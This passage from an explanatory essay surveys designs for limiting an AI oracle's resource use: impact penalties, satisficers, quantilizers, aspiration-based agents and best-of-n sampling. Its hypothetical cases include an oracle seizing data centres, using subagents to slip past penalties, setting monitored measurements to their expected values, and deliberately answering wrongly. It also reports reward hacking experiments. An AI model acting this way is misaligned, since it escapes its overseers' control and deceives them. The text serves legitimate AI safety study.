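Comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted partly closes this loophole. The agent can still use a subagent to gain more power than the penalty should allow, but not to lose more. Armstrong compared this to carrying little cash but having a bank card. He judged that subagents undermine the purpose of attainable utility preservation much more than that of relative reachability, which is to keep options open. Attainable utility preservation is therefore easier to get around, even though it is better suited to stopping an oracle from gathering resources.

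Tyler's advice to count the minions is hard to apply because it requires a definition of a minion. Armstrong asked how a robot whose program makes it pass the red button differs from a boulder that rolls past it. A commenter compared the problem to deciding who is responsible when Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, which depends on Carl's age, among other things. Armstrong's older proposal avoids the question because it relies on measurements such as a county's electricity use, which a seized data centre changes in the same way whoever seizes it. But it needs millions or even billions of measurements, and he and Levinstein acknowledged that an extremely powerful AI could take control and set them all to the expected values.

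### Newer work on impact

Progress in applying these methods beyond gridworlds has been slow. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that they require people to be able to fully observe the agent's surroundings, which rules out most places where advanced agents work. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, found that even defining low impact is hard.

This is difficult partly because people care about some changes far more than others. Victoria Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a useful measure of impact probably can't be independent of what people want. Today's language models have learned some of these preferences, but unevenly. In *HarvestBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents will give something up to avoid killing animals, every model ran over wild animals more often than farm animals. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) penalises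 only harmful changes, but an oracle with such a penalty could acquire computers freely as long as it expected no harm.

Some researchers now rank an agent's objectives, so that no amount of success at its task can justify a large side effect. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, puts the task last of five objectives, behind deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth and having a low impact. The low-impact objective uses a form of attainable utility preservation for agents that are unsure what state the world is in. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) similarly puts a limit on harm to others ahead of the agent's own goal. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, instead keep a single weighted penalty and adjust its weight as the agent works.

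Nayebi also gives the agent an explicit "spawn" action for starting subagents, and requires every subagent started this way to have the same five objectives. But an agent that can write and run programs may be able to create subagents without using that action. Nayebi proved that no program can determine, for every agent that someone has tampered with, whether it will ever misbehave. Checking for misbehavior within a limited number of steps is feasible.

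*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a way to estimate an agent's control over its surroundings from records of its behaviour. Developers could use this to notice an agent gaining power, although the records would have to include its helpers.

### What a bounded oracle needs

Humbug's oracle needs little of this if it can only compute on its own machine and print an answer. One meter measures all its computing, so a cost term on that measurement is enough to make it stop. A cap is a useful backup in case the designers set the cost far too low or forget to set one.

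An oracle that can rent computers or start other programs needs a cost term that covers those too. Ordinary accounting can handle much of this. If the oracle pays for everything out of one budget and its score falls with every dollar it spends, it gains nothing by moving the work to a subagent that costs just as much to run. In the example, the subagent was attractive only because somebody else paid for its 5,000 units.

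Accounts don't record the resources an oracle steals, so the bounded-oracle argument needs a side-effect penalty or some other reason for the oracle to leave other people's machines alone. The bridge oracle would gain so little accuracy from taking over the data centres that even a penalty based on a crude measure of impact would outweigh the gain, provided the measure also counted a takeover by a subagent.

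## Satisficing: stopping at a good-enough answer

A cost term requires designers to put a sensible number on every resource that matters. An oracle that aims for a good-enough answer seems to avoid this work, because it can stop at its target without a number for the resources that further thinking would use. Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist who helped found AI research, called this way of choosing satisficing. *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing"* (Brown, 2004) traces the idea to *Administrative Behavior*, Simon's 1947 book on how organisations make decisions.

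### The house seller

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon criticised the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his options and can calculate which is best. He saw no evidence that people do these calculations, or could do them, when a choice is at all complicated. He suggested a simpler procedure that classes outcomes as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it.

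Simon argued that a seller who would be satisfied with either $16,000 or $25,000 may never have to choose between them, because buyers often come one at a time and the seller must accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. This was his answer to the objection that $25,000 is still the better price. Looking for something good enough also saves a great deal of work. Simon estimated that there are about 10^24 ways to play the next eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game. When he looked only for moves that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100 possibilities.

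The seller could also try to find the best price to hold out for. Simon showed that this price equals the amount the seller can expect to get by refusing today's offers and following the best strategy from then on. Suppose one offer arrives each day, anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000 with equal probability, and the seller must take whatever comes on the third day. The third offer will be $15,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should refuse anything lower. Following this rule, a seller who reaches the second day can expect to get $16,250 on average, so on the first day the seller should refuse anything below that.

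To do this calculation, the seller has to know how likely each offer is on every later day. Simon's satisficer doesn't know this, so he starts with a high price and adjusts it as he sees what people offer. Simon accepted that someone who could measure the cost of searching could subtract it from the expected gain and work out how long to keep searching. Good later called this approach type II rationality. But Simon thought that people generally don't know these costs. In a 1956 companion paper on the role of the environment, he argued that an animal that only has to find food before it starves can get by with very simple rules.

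Some people expect AI to satisfice for similar reasons. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 12*, one reader argued that a machine serving billions of people could never combine all their wants into one perfect scale, so it would have to settle for doing well enough. Another replied that human minds are messy products of natural selection, and that someone designing a mind from scratch could give it a single utility function. Such a function is easy to write down for an oracle that only has to be right, so we can't assume it would satisfice unless its designers made it.

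A fixed target also works less well than the stopping formula when the designers do know the costs. On the exponential curve with τ = 10 minutes, an oracle with a target of 95% quality stops after 30 minutes, whatever a minute costs. If a perfect answer is worth 100 and each minute costs 1, the net value is 65, close to the best possible 67. If each minute costs 5, the net value is −55, whereas an oracle that took the cost into account would stop after seven minutes with a net value of 15.

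The oracle may also be unable to reach its target. On the hardest MAX-3SAT problems, no fast program can guarantee to satisfy much more than 87.5% of the clauses, so an oracle with a target of 95% might search for as long as a maximiser would. Simon expected people to lower their aspirations when they struggle to find anything satisfactory, but he also described more persistent decision-makers who keep their target and look for new options. An oracle that can't reach 95% on its own machine could likewise report its best answer and admit that it fell short, or it could start to consider using other people's machines, and nothing in the target makes it prefer to admit failure.

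### Two meanings of "good enough"

An agent can satisfice in two ways, which lead to different choices. It can accept an action whose expected utility is good enough, or it can treat certain outcomes as good enough and ignore any further improvement. Let U be the utility of an outcome, E[U] the expected utility of an action, and k the threshold.

A threshold satisficer maximises min(E[U], k), where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers, so any action whose expected utility is at least k is good enough. A capped satisficer maximises E[min(U, k)]. It counts every outcome with utility above k as worth exactly k before taking the average.

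A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's 2011 LessWrong post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* used a gamble to distinguish a threshold satisficer from a capped one. Suppose k is nine paperclips, and an agent can take a gamble with a 10^−100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips and otherwise make none. The expected number is 10^−100 × 10^101 = 10, which is more than nine, so a threshold satisficer would find the gamble and nine certain paperclips equally acceptable, even though the gamble will almost certainly produce none. A capped satisficer counts the 10^101 paperclips as nine, which makes the gamble worth only 9 × 10^−100, so it prefers the nine certain paperclips.

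The capped version handles gambles more sensibly but is harder to satisfy. In Armstrong's example, an agent with a target of nine stops once it is 90% sure it has built ten paperclips, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. A capped satisficer would value the same situation at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and could still gain by checking for and correcting mistakes.

The cap does not help with an oracle that must reach 95% confidence. Suppose a right answer has a utility of 1, a wrong one 0, and k = 0.95. The bridge oracle's three plans then score as follows.

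| Plan | Chance of being right | Threshold satisficer | Capped satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 90% | 0.90 | 0.855 |
| Simulate for a day | 99% | 0.95 | 0.9405 |
| Take over the data centres | 99.99% | 0.95 | 0.9499 |

The capped satisficer takes over the data centres, just as a maximiser would. Being right is the best possible outcome, so the cap multiplies every score by 0.95 without changing their order. The threshold satisficer rejects the immediate answer but is indifferent between running the simulations and taking over the data centres.

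A cap is more useful when answers vary in quality. A delivery company could count any route within 3% of the shortest as perfect. An oracle that had found such a route would gain almost nothing by proving which route is shortest.

Bostrom found this kind of goal inadequate. In *Superintelligence* he imagined an AI that has to make between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips. The range makes the target easier to hit, but the AI still has the same residual doubt about whether it has hit it, and so the same reason to keep counting.

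### Why a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser

Armstrong's post is about a satisficer that can rewrite its own program. He argued that such an agent has an easy way to reach its target, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. He based this on an inequality:

E[U, if an agent exists that maximises U] ≥ E[U, if an agent exists that satisfices U].

Armstrong argued that a satisficer may have reason to become a maximiser, because it sometimes makes a different decision from a maximiser and does worse. He allowed an exception for cases where others punish an agent specifically for being a maximiser. Suppose a satisficer has found a complicated strategy that would reach its target. It could carry out the strategy itself, or it could rewrite itself as a maximiser and reach the target that way. Armstrong thought the second option would be easier if the rewriting is simple. He concluded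 that, unless designers ban every variant of this trick, we should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

The inequality shows only that a maximiser would do at least as well. This doesn't establish that a satisficer would become one, because a satisficer doesn't care about doing better once it has reached its threshold. A commenter made this point, asking why an agent that expected to do well enough as a satisficer would not remain one. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximiser is enough to meet the target, whereas remaining a satisficer might not be.

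A commenter called BruceyB supplied a case in which it is not enough. Sally the Satisficer, whose target is nine paperclips, appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, because they meet her target. Before the toss, her expected result as a satisficer is therefore

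½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which is below nine. A maximiser would refuse the nine and take the ten, so its expected result is

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

Becoming a maximiser meets Sally's target and remaining a satisficer does not, so she rewrites herself.

An oracle could end up in Sally's position if its designers asked for an average accuracy of 95%. Suppose half of its questions are hard and it can't get above 92% on them. On the easy ones it reaches 95% quickly and could reach 99% with more work. If it always stops at 95% on the easy questions, its average is only 93.5%. If it becomes a maximiser, its average is 95.5%. But it could instead raise its target on the easy questions to 98%, which brings the average to 95%. Similarly, Sally only needed to promise herself that she would refuse one prize. Both examples give an agent a reason to try harder at a particular point, but not a reason to maximise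 forever.

Other commenters noticed that Sally has a problem only because she decides one step at a time. A satisficer that chose its whole strategy before the toss would plan to refuse the nine paperclips and would not need to rewrite itself. Armstrong accepted this but took it as further support for his view, since such an agent would already behave like a maximiser. It has to behave that way in the game show because only one strategy reaches the target. Another commenter pointed out that when several strategies reach the target, the agent can still choose among them in its usual way.

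The game show also depends on Sally being a threshold satisficer. A capped satisficer with k = 9 would count ten paperclips as nine, so it would expect 8.5 whether or not it rewrote itself. One commenter therefore argued that a satisficer's contentment belongs inside its utility function, and that Armstrong had caused the problem by leaving it outside. Armstrong replied that such an agent is "just a utility maximiser with a bounded utility function". On his account, threshold satisficers tend to become maximisers, and capped ones are maximisers from the start. The commenter agreed, and they concluded that they had disagreed only about words.

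But how dangerous a maximiser is depends on the utility function it maximises. If U is V·q − c·r, with a meter that covers everything the oracle uses, a satisficer that rewrote itself would become the type II oracle described earlier, which thinks for 23 minutes and stops. Armstrong's argument is a reason to worry about an oracle whose designers left resource use out of U and relied on the threshold to restrain it.

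### Which good-enough plan the oracle chooses

Armstrong returned to the subject in 2015 and concluded that the real problem was different. The definition of a satisficer doesn't require it to do only the minimum needed to reach its goal, although people imagine that it will. In his example, a satisficer can reach its target by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could just press the button, or it could first write an enormous work of Harry Potter fan fiction or send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese. All of these plans meet the target, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another.

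A threshold satisficer constantly has to choose between plans that are all good enough. A maximiser rarely faces such a choice, because it would need two plans with exactly equal expected utility. Simon's answer was that people take the first satisfactory option they find. This tells us which offer the house seller will take, because buyers arrive in a definite order. But Simon admitted that when a chess player sees several ways to win, he had no theory of which one the player would examine first.

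The order in which an oracle considers plans matters a great deal. If the bridge oracle starts with calculations on its own machine, it finds the day of simulations and stops looking. Bostrom worried that the AI might come across a maximiser's plan first. He gave no reason to think this would usually happen, and it would be odd for a program that starts with simple calculations, but a threshold doesn't guarantee that the program will start with them.

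A threshold satisficer can even accept a risk that a maximiser would refuse. Suppose people will switch the oracle off before it answers if they catch it trying to seize the data centres. A maximiser can get a 99% chance of being right from simulations, so it would refuse the takeover if the chance of getting caught was above about 1%. A satisficer can choose any plan that gives it at least a 95% chance of being right, so it could accept an almost 5% chance of getting caught.

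A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* suggested having the agent choose the fastest acceptable plan, and another replied that this turns it into a maximiser of speed. Favouring speed is also a poor way to limit resource use, since an oracle with more hardware can finish sooner. Designers would do better to have the oracle choose the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources. But they would then have to measure its resource use, including what its subagents use and what it uses on other people's machines, which satisficing seemed to make unnecessary.

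A satisficer could also have an upper limit. In the 2011 discussion, a commenter described an agent that gets a utility of 1 if it expects to make between 8 and 11 paperclips, and 0 otherwise. Such an agent would not want to become a paperclip maximiser, because a maximiser would soon make too many. Armstrong developed the idea in 2017 as the doubly bounded satisficer, which tries to keep its expected utility between two limits. This answers his earlier argument, because the inequality now gives the agent a reason not to become a maximiser.

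For an oracle, though, an upper limit on the chance of being right doesn't limit resource use. Suppose the oracle must keep that chance between 95% and 99.5%. The day of simulations would be acceptable because it gives 99%, while the takeover would exceed the limit at 99.99%. But the oracle could take over the data centres and then deliberately give a wrong answer one time in a hundred, which would lower its chance of being right to 98.99%. It would also have to get 1+1 wrong now and then, because it would otherwise be too certain of the answer. An upper limit on resource use would be more sensible, but that is the same as a resource cap.

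### Counting the goals that lead to power

In 2021, Alexander Turner showed that a version of the theorem he and his colleagues had proved about optimal policies also applies to satisficers. The full argument is in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which he wrote with Prasad Tadepalli. Their satisficer is equally likely to pick any option whose expected utility reaches its threshold.

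They illustrate the result with Pac-Man, who can die, get a cherry or get an apple. These outcomes are given utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in every possible order, and the satisficer's threshold is 3.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | What a maximiser does | Satisficer's chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | survives | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | survives | 100% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | survives | 50% |
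| 5 | 0 | 10 | survives | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | dies | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | dies | 50% |

The satisficer is more likely to survive than to die in two of the six cases, and equally likely to do either in the other four. Its average chance of surviving across all six is two-thirds, the same as the maximiser's.

The theorem generalises this count. If the outcomes that require staying alire or gaining power include n separate copies of the outcomes that don't, then at least n times as many arrangements of the utilities favour staying alive or gaining power. This holds for any agent whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of its options, including one that tries to get as little utility as possible. The tendency therefore comes from the number of options that power makes available and has little to do with the agent's ambition. If 99 out of every 100 plans that give an oracle 95% confidence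 involve other people's computers, a satisficer that picks among them at random will use those computers 99% of the time.

This depends on the random choice. Suppose Pac-Man considers the options in a fixed order and takes the first one that reaches 3. He dies in four of the six cases if he considers death first, but survives in all six if he considers the cherry and the apple first. The theorem doesn't cover a fixed order, because the choice then depends on something other than expected utility. Simon's satisficer, who takes the first satisfactory option, can therefore be much safer or much more dangerous than Turner and Tadepalli's, depending on where the search starts.

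The theorem also assumes that changing some setting of the agent, such as its utility function, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. Turner and Tadepalli call such an agent retargetable. One of their examples is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, which has a key in the first room and a sword a few rooms away. A retargetable agent stays in the first room if the key earns more reward, and leaves to fetch the sword if its designers swap the two rewards. An older learning method called DQN never found its way out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could send it after the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will produce more retargetable agents, and that most reward settings will then produce agents that seek power.

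Asking an oracle a new question changes which answer is right but leaves any penalty for stolen computing in place. The ability to answer any question therefore doesn't make an oracle retargetable in the theorem's sense, which involves exchanging the values of two outcomes. For example, the two outcomes might be a right answer from the oracle's own computer and a right answer from a stolen data centre. Exchanging their values produces an oracle that prefers to steal, which is the goal designers rule out when they include the penalty.

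Thorstad objected to the swapped rewards in the earlier theorem for a similar reason, and he expects many of his points to apply to its successors. Turner and Tadepalli don't claim to have proved that anyone will build a dangerous agent, and they say their results are no cause for concern in some cases, such as when an AI shares human interests. Their count is more relevant when designers barely control the training process, since it might then produce almost any goal.

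Designers can also make smaller mistakes, such as putting the meter on the wrong machine. In the earlier example, answering alone scored 85 and recruiting a subagent scored 98.9, so a maximiser would always recruit the subagent. A satisficer with a threshold of 80 would accept either plan, so if it chose at random, it would recruit the subagent half the time. With a threshold of 90, it would always recruit the subagent, because answering alone scores too low. If the meter covered everything, a satisficer with a threshold of 80 would answer alone.

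## Alternatives to maximising: quantilizers and aspiration-based agents

A bare threshold gives a satisficer no way to choose among acceptable plans, so it may run the day of simulations or take over the data centres. Researchers have proposed two designs that add a way to choose. A quantilizer favours plans that a trusted source would ordinarily produce. An aspiration-based agent aims for a target and uses separate safety criteria to choose among the ways of reaching it.

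Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that she was worried about goals that leave out something people care about. For example, an AI whose only goal is to make money on the stock market has no reason to avoid causing a crash. Such a goal does most damage when the AI finds a strange and extreme way to pursue it, so a quantilizer mostly keeps to ordinary plans.

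### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which is a trusted source of actions with a probability for each. This could be a model that imitates what human engineers do. The quantilizer then chooses in four steps:

1. It considers the actions the source might take and how likely each one is.
2. It ranks them by expected utility.
3. It keeps the best-ranked actions, up to a total probability of q.
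4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

Suppose about 90% of engineers would answer the question about the bridge at once, 10% would simulate for a day, and one in a million would take over the data centres. The takeover ranks first because it gives the best chance of being right. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer keeps the top 1%, which consists of the takeover (0.0001%) and some of the simulations (0.9999%). It therefore has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking over the data centres, and otherwise simulates for a day.

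The same reasoning limits the expected harm from all actions together. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and h(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. Dropping the lower-ranked actions multiplies the probability of any other action by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Adding up the harm over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)·h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)·h(a).

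The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful, as long as those actions are rare in the base distribution. Taylor also proved that no other way of choosing gets more expected utility under the same limit. A discussion of quantilizers in *Explained Simply* treats this theorem as the important part of her work.

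The choice of q matters a great deal. Suppose a correct answer about the bridge is worth 100 and a takeover does 10,000 worth of harm that the oracle's utility function leaves out.

| q | Chance of a takeover | Expected value of the answer | Expected harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 90.9 | 0.01 | 90.9 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.0 | 0.1 | 98.9 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.0 | 1 | 98.0 |
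| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.0 | 10 | 89.0 |
| 0.000001 | certain | 99.99 | 10,000 | −9,900 |

One engineer in ten would run the simulations, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would run them too. Lowering q further hardly improves the answer and makes the takeover more likely, and at q = 0.000001 the quantilizer is effectively a maximiser.

### Ten thousand questions

The bound applies to each question separately, and an oracle answers many. With q = 0.01, the chance of at least one takeover in 10,000 independent questions is

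1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63,

or about 63%. With q = 0.1 it is about 9.5%, and for the engineers themselves about 1%. A popular oracle could receive 10,000 questions in its first hour. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations in which Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly.

Plans with many steps cause a similar problem. If a harmful plan has ten steps, each of which people take one time in ten, people would complete the whole plan only once in ten billion attempts. But an agent that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1 could take every step with certainty, if each ranks first when its turn comes. Ranking whole plans avoids this, because the factor 1/q then applies only once. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* describes a version of quantilization that chooses whole policies in Markov decision processes, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

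### Where a safe base distribution would come from

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The apple is very likely to be fine, even if nobody has inspected it. The difficulty is finding a heap that can be relied on to have so few rotten apples.

Human behaviour is the usual suggestion for the source of a quantilizer's actions, and a language model trained only to predict human writing would be a convenient imitation of it. But people sometimes commit fraud and break into computers, and a model may imitate them imperfectly. Very small probabilities are also hard to check. To be 95% confident that a source takes over data centres less than once in a million actions, testers would have to examine about three million actions and find no takeovers. One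 participant in an online discussion at Forethought, a research organisation, said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

A careless choice of base distribution removes a quantilizer's protection. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* also covers quantilizers whose base distribution is uniform, meaning that every option is equally likely. Such a quantilizer has the same weakness as a satisficer that picks at random.

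A source that is safe but seldom gives good answers has the opposite problem. Suppose only one in a billion of its actions leads to a good answer. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would find one at most once in ten million tries. To find one reliably, q would have to be about one in a billion, and the bound would then allow a one-in-a-million takeover to become certain. If the source attempts a takeover once in a million actions, and designers want no more than one takeover in 10,000 questions, good answers have to make up at least 1% of what the source produces.

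This is a serious limitation for an oracle that should outperform people. Mathematicians tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, so a quantilizer based on their attempts would almost certainly have produced another failed proof, though an unusually good one. A quantilizer is much better suited to planning Humbug's delivery routes, since ordinary programs already find good ones.

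Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when the guarantee holds. There must be a limit on how much good an action can do that the utility function doesn't measure. Suppose the engineers who answer at once also close the bridge as a precaution, and the utility function doesn't count this. A quantilizer would discard their approach and lose the benefit. If such benefits could be arbitrarily large, only pure imitation would keep any guarantee.

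Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a misleading score. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but scored points for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but scored points for leaning. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The base distributions came from recordings of people playing, with 901 games for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball. The quantilizers learned to imitate the recordings with the highest scores.

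Programs trained to maximise the misleading score exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better by the designer's real standard. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks. One of those was pinball, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee, so the guarantee did not predict where quantilizers would be most useful.

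### Aiming for a target

Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads a project on agents that don't maximise anything about the world. Each agent instead has an aspiration, which in the simplest case is a target for the average value of some quantity. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) collects the project's posts.

*Formal framework, basic algorithm* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024) uses the example of a robot butler that buys apples. A household eats 21 apples a week and wants five in reserve, so if it has x apples left, the butler's target is 21 + (5 − x). Buying more than that is as much a failure as buying fewer. The butler only has to meet the target on average, because the errors should roughly cancel out over many weeks.

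An agent could meet such a target in a terrible way. Told to return the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level, it could cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect on the toss of a coin, weighted so that the expected temperature was exactly right. Heitzig and his colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that looks for moderate actions and passes the target along from step to step.

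The agent first works out the lowest and highest average result it could still get after each action. In a small version of the example, the butler wants 2.5 apples on average and can buy one or two packs of three at the market. If it walks there, it can get between 3 and 6 apples. The bus arrives in time only two times out of three, so if it takes the bus, it can get between 2 and 4 on average. If it stays at home, it gets none.

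The butler then picks one action that falls short of the target and one that overshoots, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target. It could walk to the market with probability 5/6 and buy one pack, since 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. Or it could take the bus, whose range of 2 to 4 already includes 2.5. The target is a quarter of the way along that range, so if the bus arrives in time, the butler adopts a new target a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. The bus arrives in time two times out of three, so the average is still 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5. Heitzig and his colleagues proved that this method always meets the target on average if the target is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct.

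An oracle with a target of 95% accuracy could reach it by running the day of simulations five times out of nine and answering at once the other four. It could also do so by taking over the data centres about half the time and otherwise answering at once. The target alone doesn't rule out the second policy, so a lot depends on what else the designers specify.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extended the method to several quantities at once. A shopper's aspiration might be ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. An oracle's could be at least a 95% chance of being right, at most a one-in-a-million chance of using other people's computers, and an average of no more than 100 processor-hours per question. This would allow the simulations and exclude the takeover. The oracle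 also wouldn't have to give wrong answers on purpose, because the accuracy condition has no upper limit below 100%.

The designers still need a meter that covers everything the oracle uses, including its subagents. A limit on the average is also weaker than a cap, because an oracle could stay within an average of 100 processor-hours per question while using 100,000 on one question in a thousand.

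Many policies will usually meet an aspiration, and Dima and colleagues suggested several criteria for choosing among them. The agent could prefer actions with predictable results, or actions close to what people do in similar situations. It could also avoid disordering potential, a measure of how unpredictable the agent could make the world if it malfunctioned or tried to. An agent that controlled every data centre on Earth would have very high disordering potential. They advised against minimising any of these measures outright, because the design is meant to avoid extreme optimisation. Instead, they proposed choosing at random, with safer actions more likely.

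They also thought that choosing at random among adequate actions was useful in itself, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. Turner and Tadepalli's argument suggests that this reasoning fails when most adequate plans involve gaining power. An oracle that can act outside its own machine therefore needs the safety criteria.

In small early tests, Dumas and Heitzig (2023), in *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, trained agents to reach a target reward by trial and error. The results were promising in a simple game with several levers that pay out different rewards, but disappointing in gridworlds. Some agents underestimated the rewards still to come, collected too much at the start, and avoided rewards later to bring the average back down. An agent with a target needs accurate estimates of how much reward each action will bring, whereas a maximiser only has to know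 which action is best.

A reader of that post asked whether a powerful agent would try unreasonably hard to make sure it hit its target. Heitzig replied that the agent aims for an average result over many trials, not for a high probability of hitting the number exactly. If this holds in practice, it removes one reason for endless checking, because an oracle that is meant to be right 95% of the time, and expects to be, gains nothing by becoming more certain.

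### Sampling answers from a language model

Best-of-n sampling, already common with language models, is close to quantilization. The model writes n answers to a question, another program called a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The chance that a given answer is among the n samples is at most n times its chance in a single sample. Best-of-100 therefore has the same bound on harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, if the unmodified language model is the base distribution and writing the extra samples does no harm itself. *Explained Simply* describes best-of-n sampling as simpler than quantilization and almost as good.

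It also fixes how many answers the model writes, because people choose n. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that each extra answer adds less than the one before, while the resources used to write answers keep growing. This is the same trade-off as in the stopping formula.

However, more sampling can make the chosen answer worse. A reward model is an approximation, and the highest-scoring answer is often overrated. Suppose the scores are badly wrong for the highest-scoring 5% of answers. A single sample has a 5% chance of being one of these. The best of ten has a 40% chance, and the best of fifty has a 92% chance, since 1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92.

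In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) tested a case like this with 60,000 answers to one prompt. They altered the scores so that, near the top, a higher score meant a worse answer. As n increased, the true quality of the chosen answer first rose and then fell. They compared best-of-n with a softer method that picks answer i with probability proportional to e^(λ·score), where λ sets how strongly it favours high scores. With a well-chosen λ and misleading scores in only the top 5%, the softer method improved expected quality by about 10% over best-of-n from around 50 samples onwards. Finding the best λ this way requires some reliable measurements of true quality.

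The decline can start at a small n. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which quality fell once n went above 16. A quarter of the human preferences used for training in that experiment were wrong, which is a realistic rate of disagreement. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), combining several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

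*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports a test of a cap much like the one in a capped satisficer. The experiment steered a language model towards higher scores while it wrote. The model answered 1,000 prompts, and GPT-4 compared 300 of the answers with the unsteered model's. Under strong steering without a cap, GPT-4 judged the steered answers to be at least as good less than 40% of the time, even though their scores had gone up. With a tight cap on the score, this decline did not occur even under strong steering.

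Results for robots are less encouraging. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The experiment ran 60 test cases ten times each, with 75 candidate actions at a time. Softer selection helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every type of scoring error.

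These experiments qualify the claim that more computing power always makes an answer a little more likely to be right. When the scores are unreliable, designers have a reason to stop the search early even if computing is free. But an oracle that maximises the score would keep searching while its answers got worse. Where a nearly perfect check exists, as Lean provides for proofs, more samples can only help, so the only reason to limit them is the cost of computing.

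### Building or becoming a stronger optimiser

The main objection to all these designs is that a limited optimiser may not stay limited. Armstrong made this argument about satisficers, and a contributor to *Soft optimizer* states it more generally. Satisficing is "reflectively consistent", because a satisficer is content to build another satisficer, but it isn't "reflectively stable", because it may be just as content to build something else. The agent could start maximising even without rewriting itself or creating a subagent, because at many points in its reasoning, taking the highest-ranked option is as easy as taking a random good one.

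MIRI replies that building a maximiser may be an excellent way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. The bound covers this action like any other, so a quantilizer will seldom build a maximiser if the trusted source almost never does. This protection depends on delegation being very rare in the source. Engineers now routinely hand work to AI agents, so a base distribution drawn from their recent behaviour could make delegating to a stronger system quite likely.

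An aspiration-based agent has less use for a maximiser, because a maximiser would overshoot the agent's target. But the coin toss between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect shows that an agent can hit a moderate average by combining extreme plans. Even the basic algorithm can behave like a maximiser or a minimiser for the rest of a task if it picks an action whose range doesn't include the target. Heitzig and his colleagues suggest using narrower ranges based on more moderate behaviour. They would also need a safety criterion that counts handing over control as dangerous.

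People may also replace a limited oracle because they want better answers. They would have little reason to do so for the bridge, since the quantilizer's simulations are already almost as accurate as those a takeover would allow. They would be much more tempted for a question like the Riemann hypothesis, which the trusted source almost never answers well.

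## Oracles whose goal ends with the answer

Quantilizers and aspiration-based agents limit how hard an oracle pursues its goal. Designers can instead limit what the goal covers, so that gathering resources would not raise the oracle's score. Such an oracle can still be a maximiser, but if the design works, it has no reason to take over other people's data centres.

### Scoring answers that nobody reads

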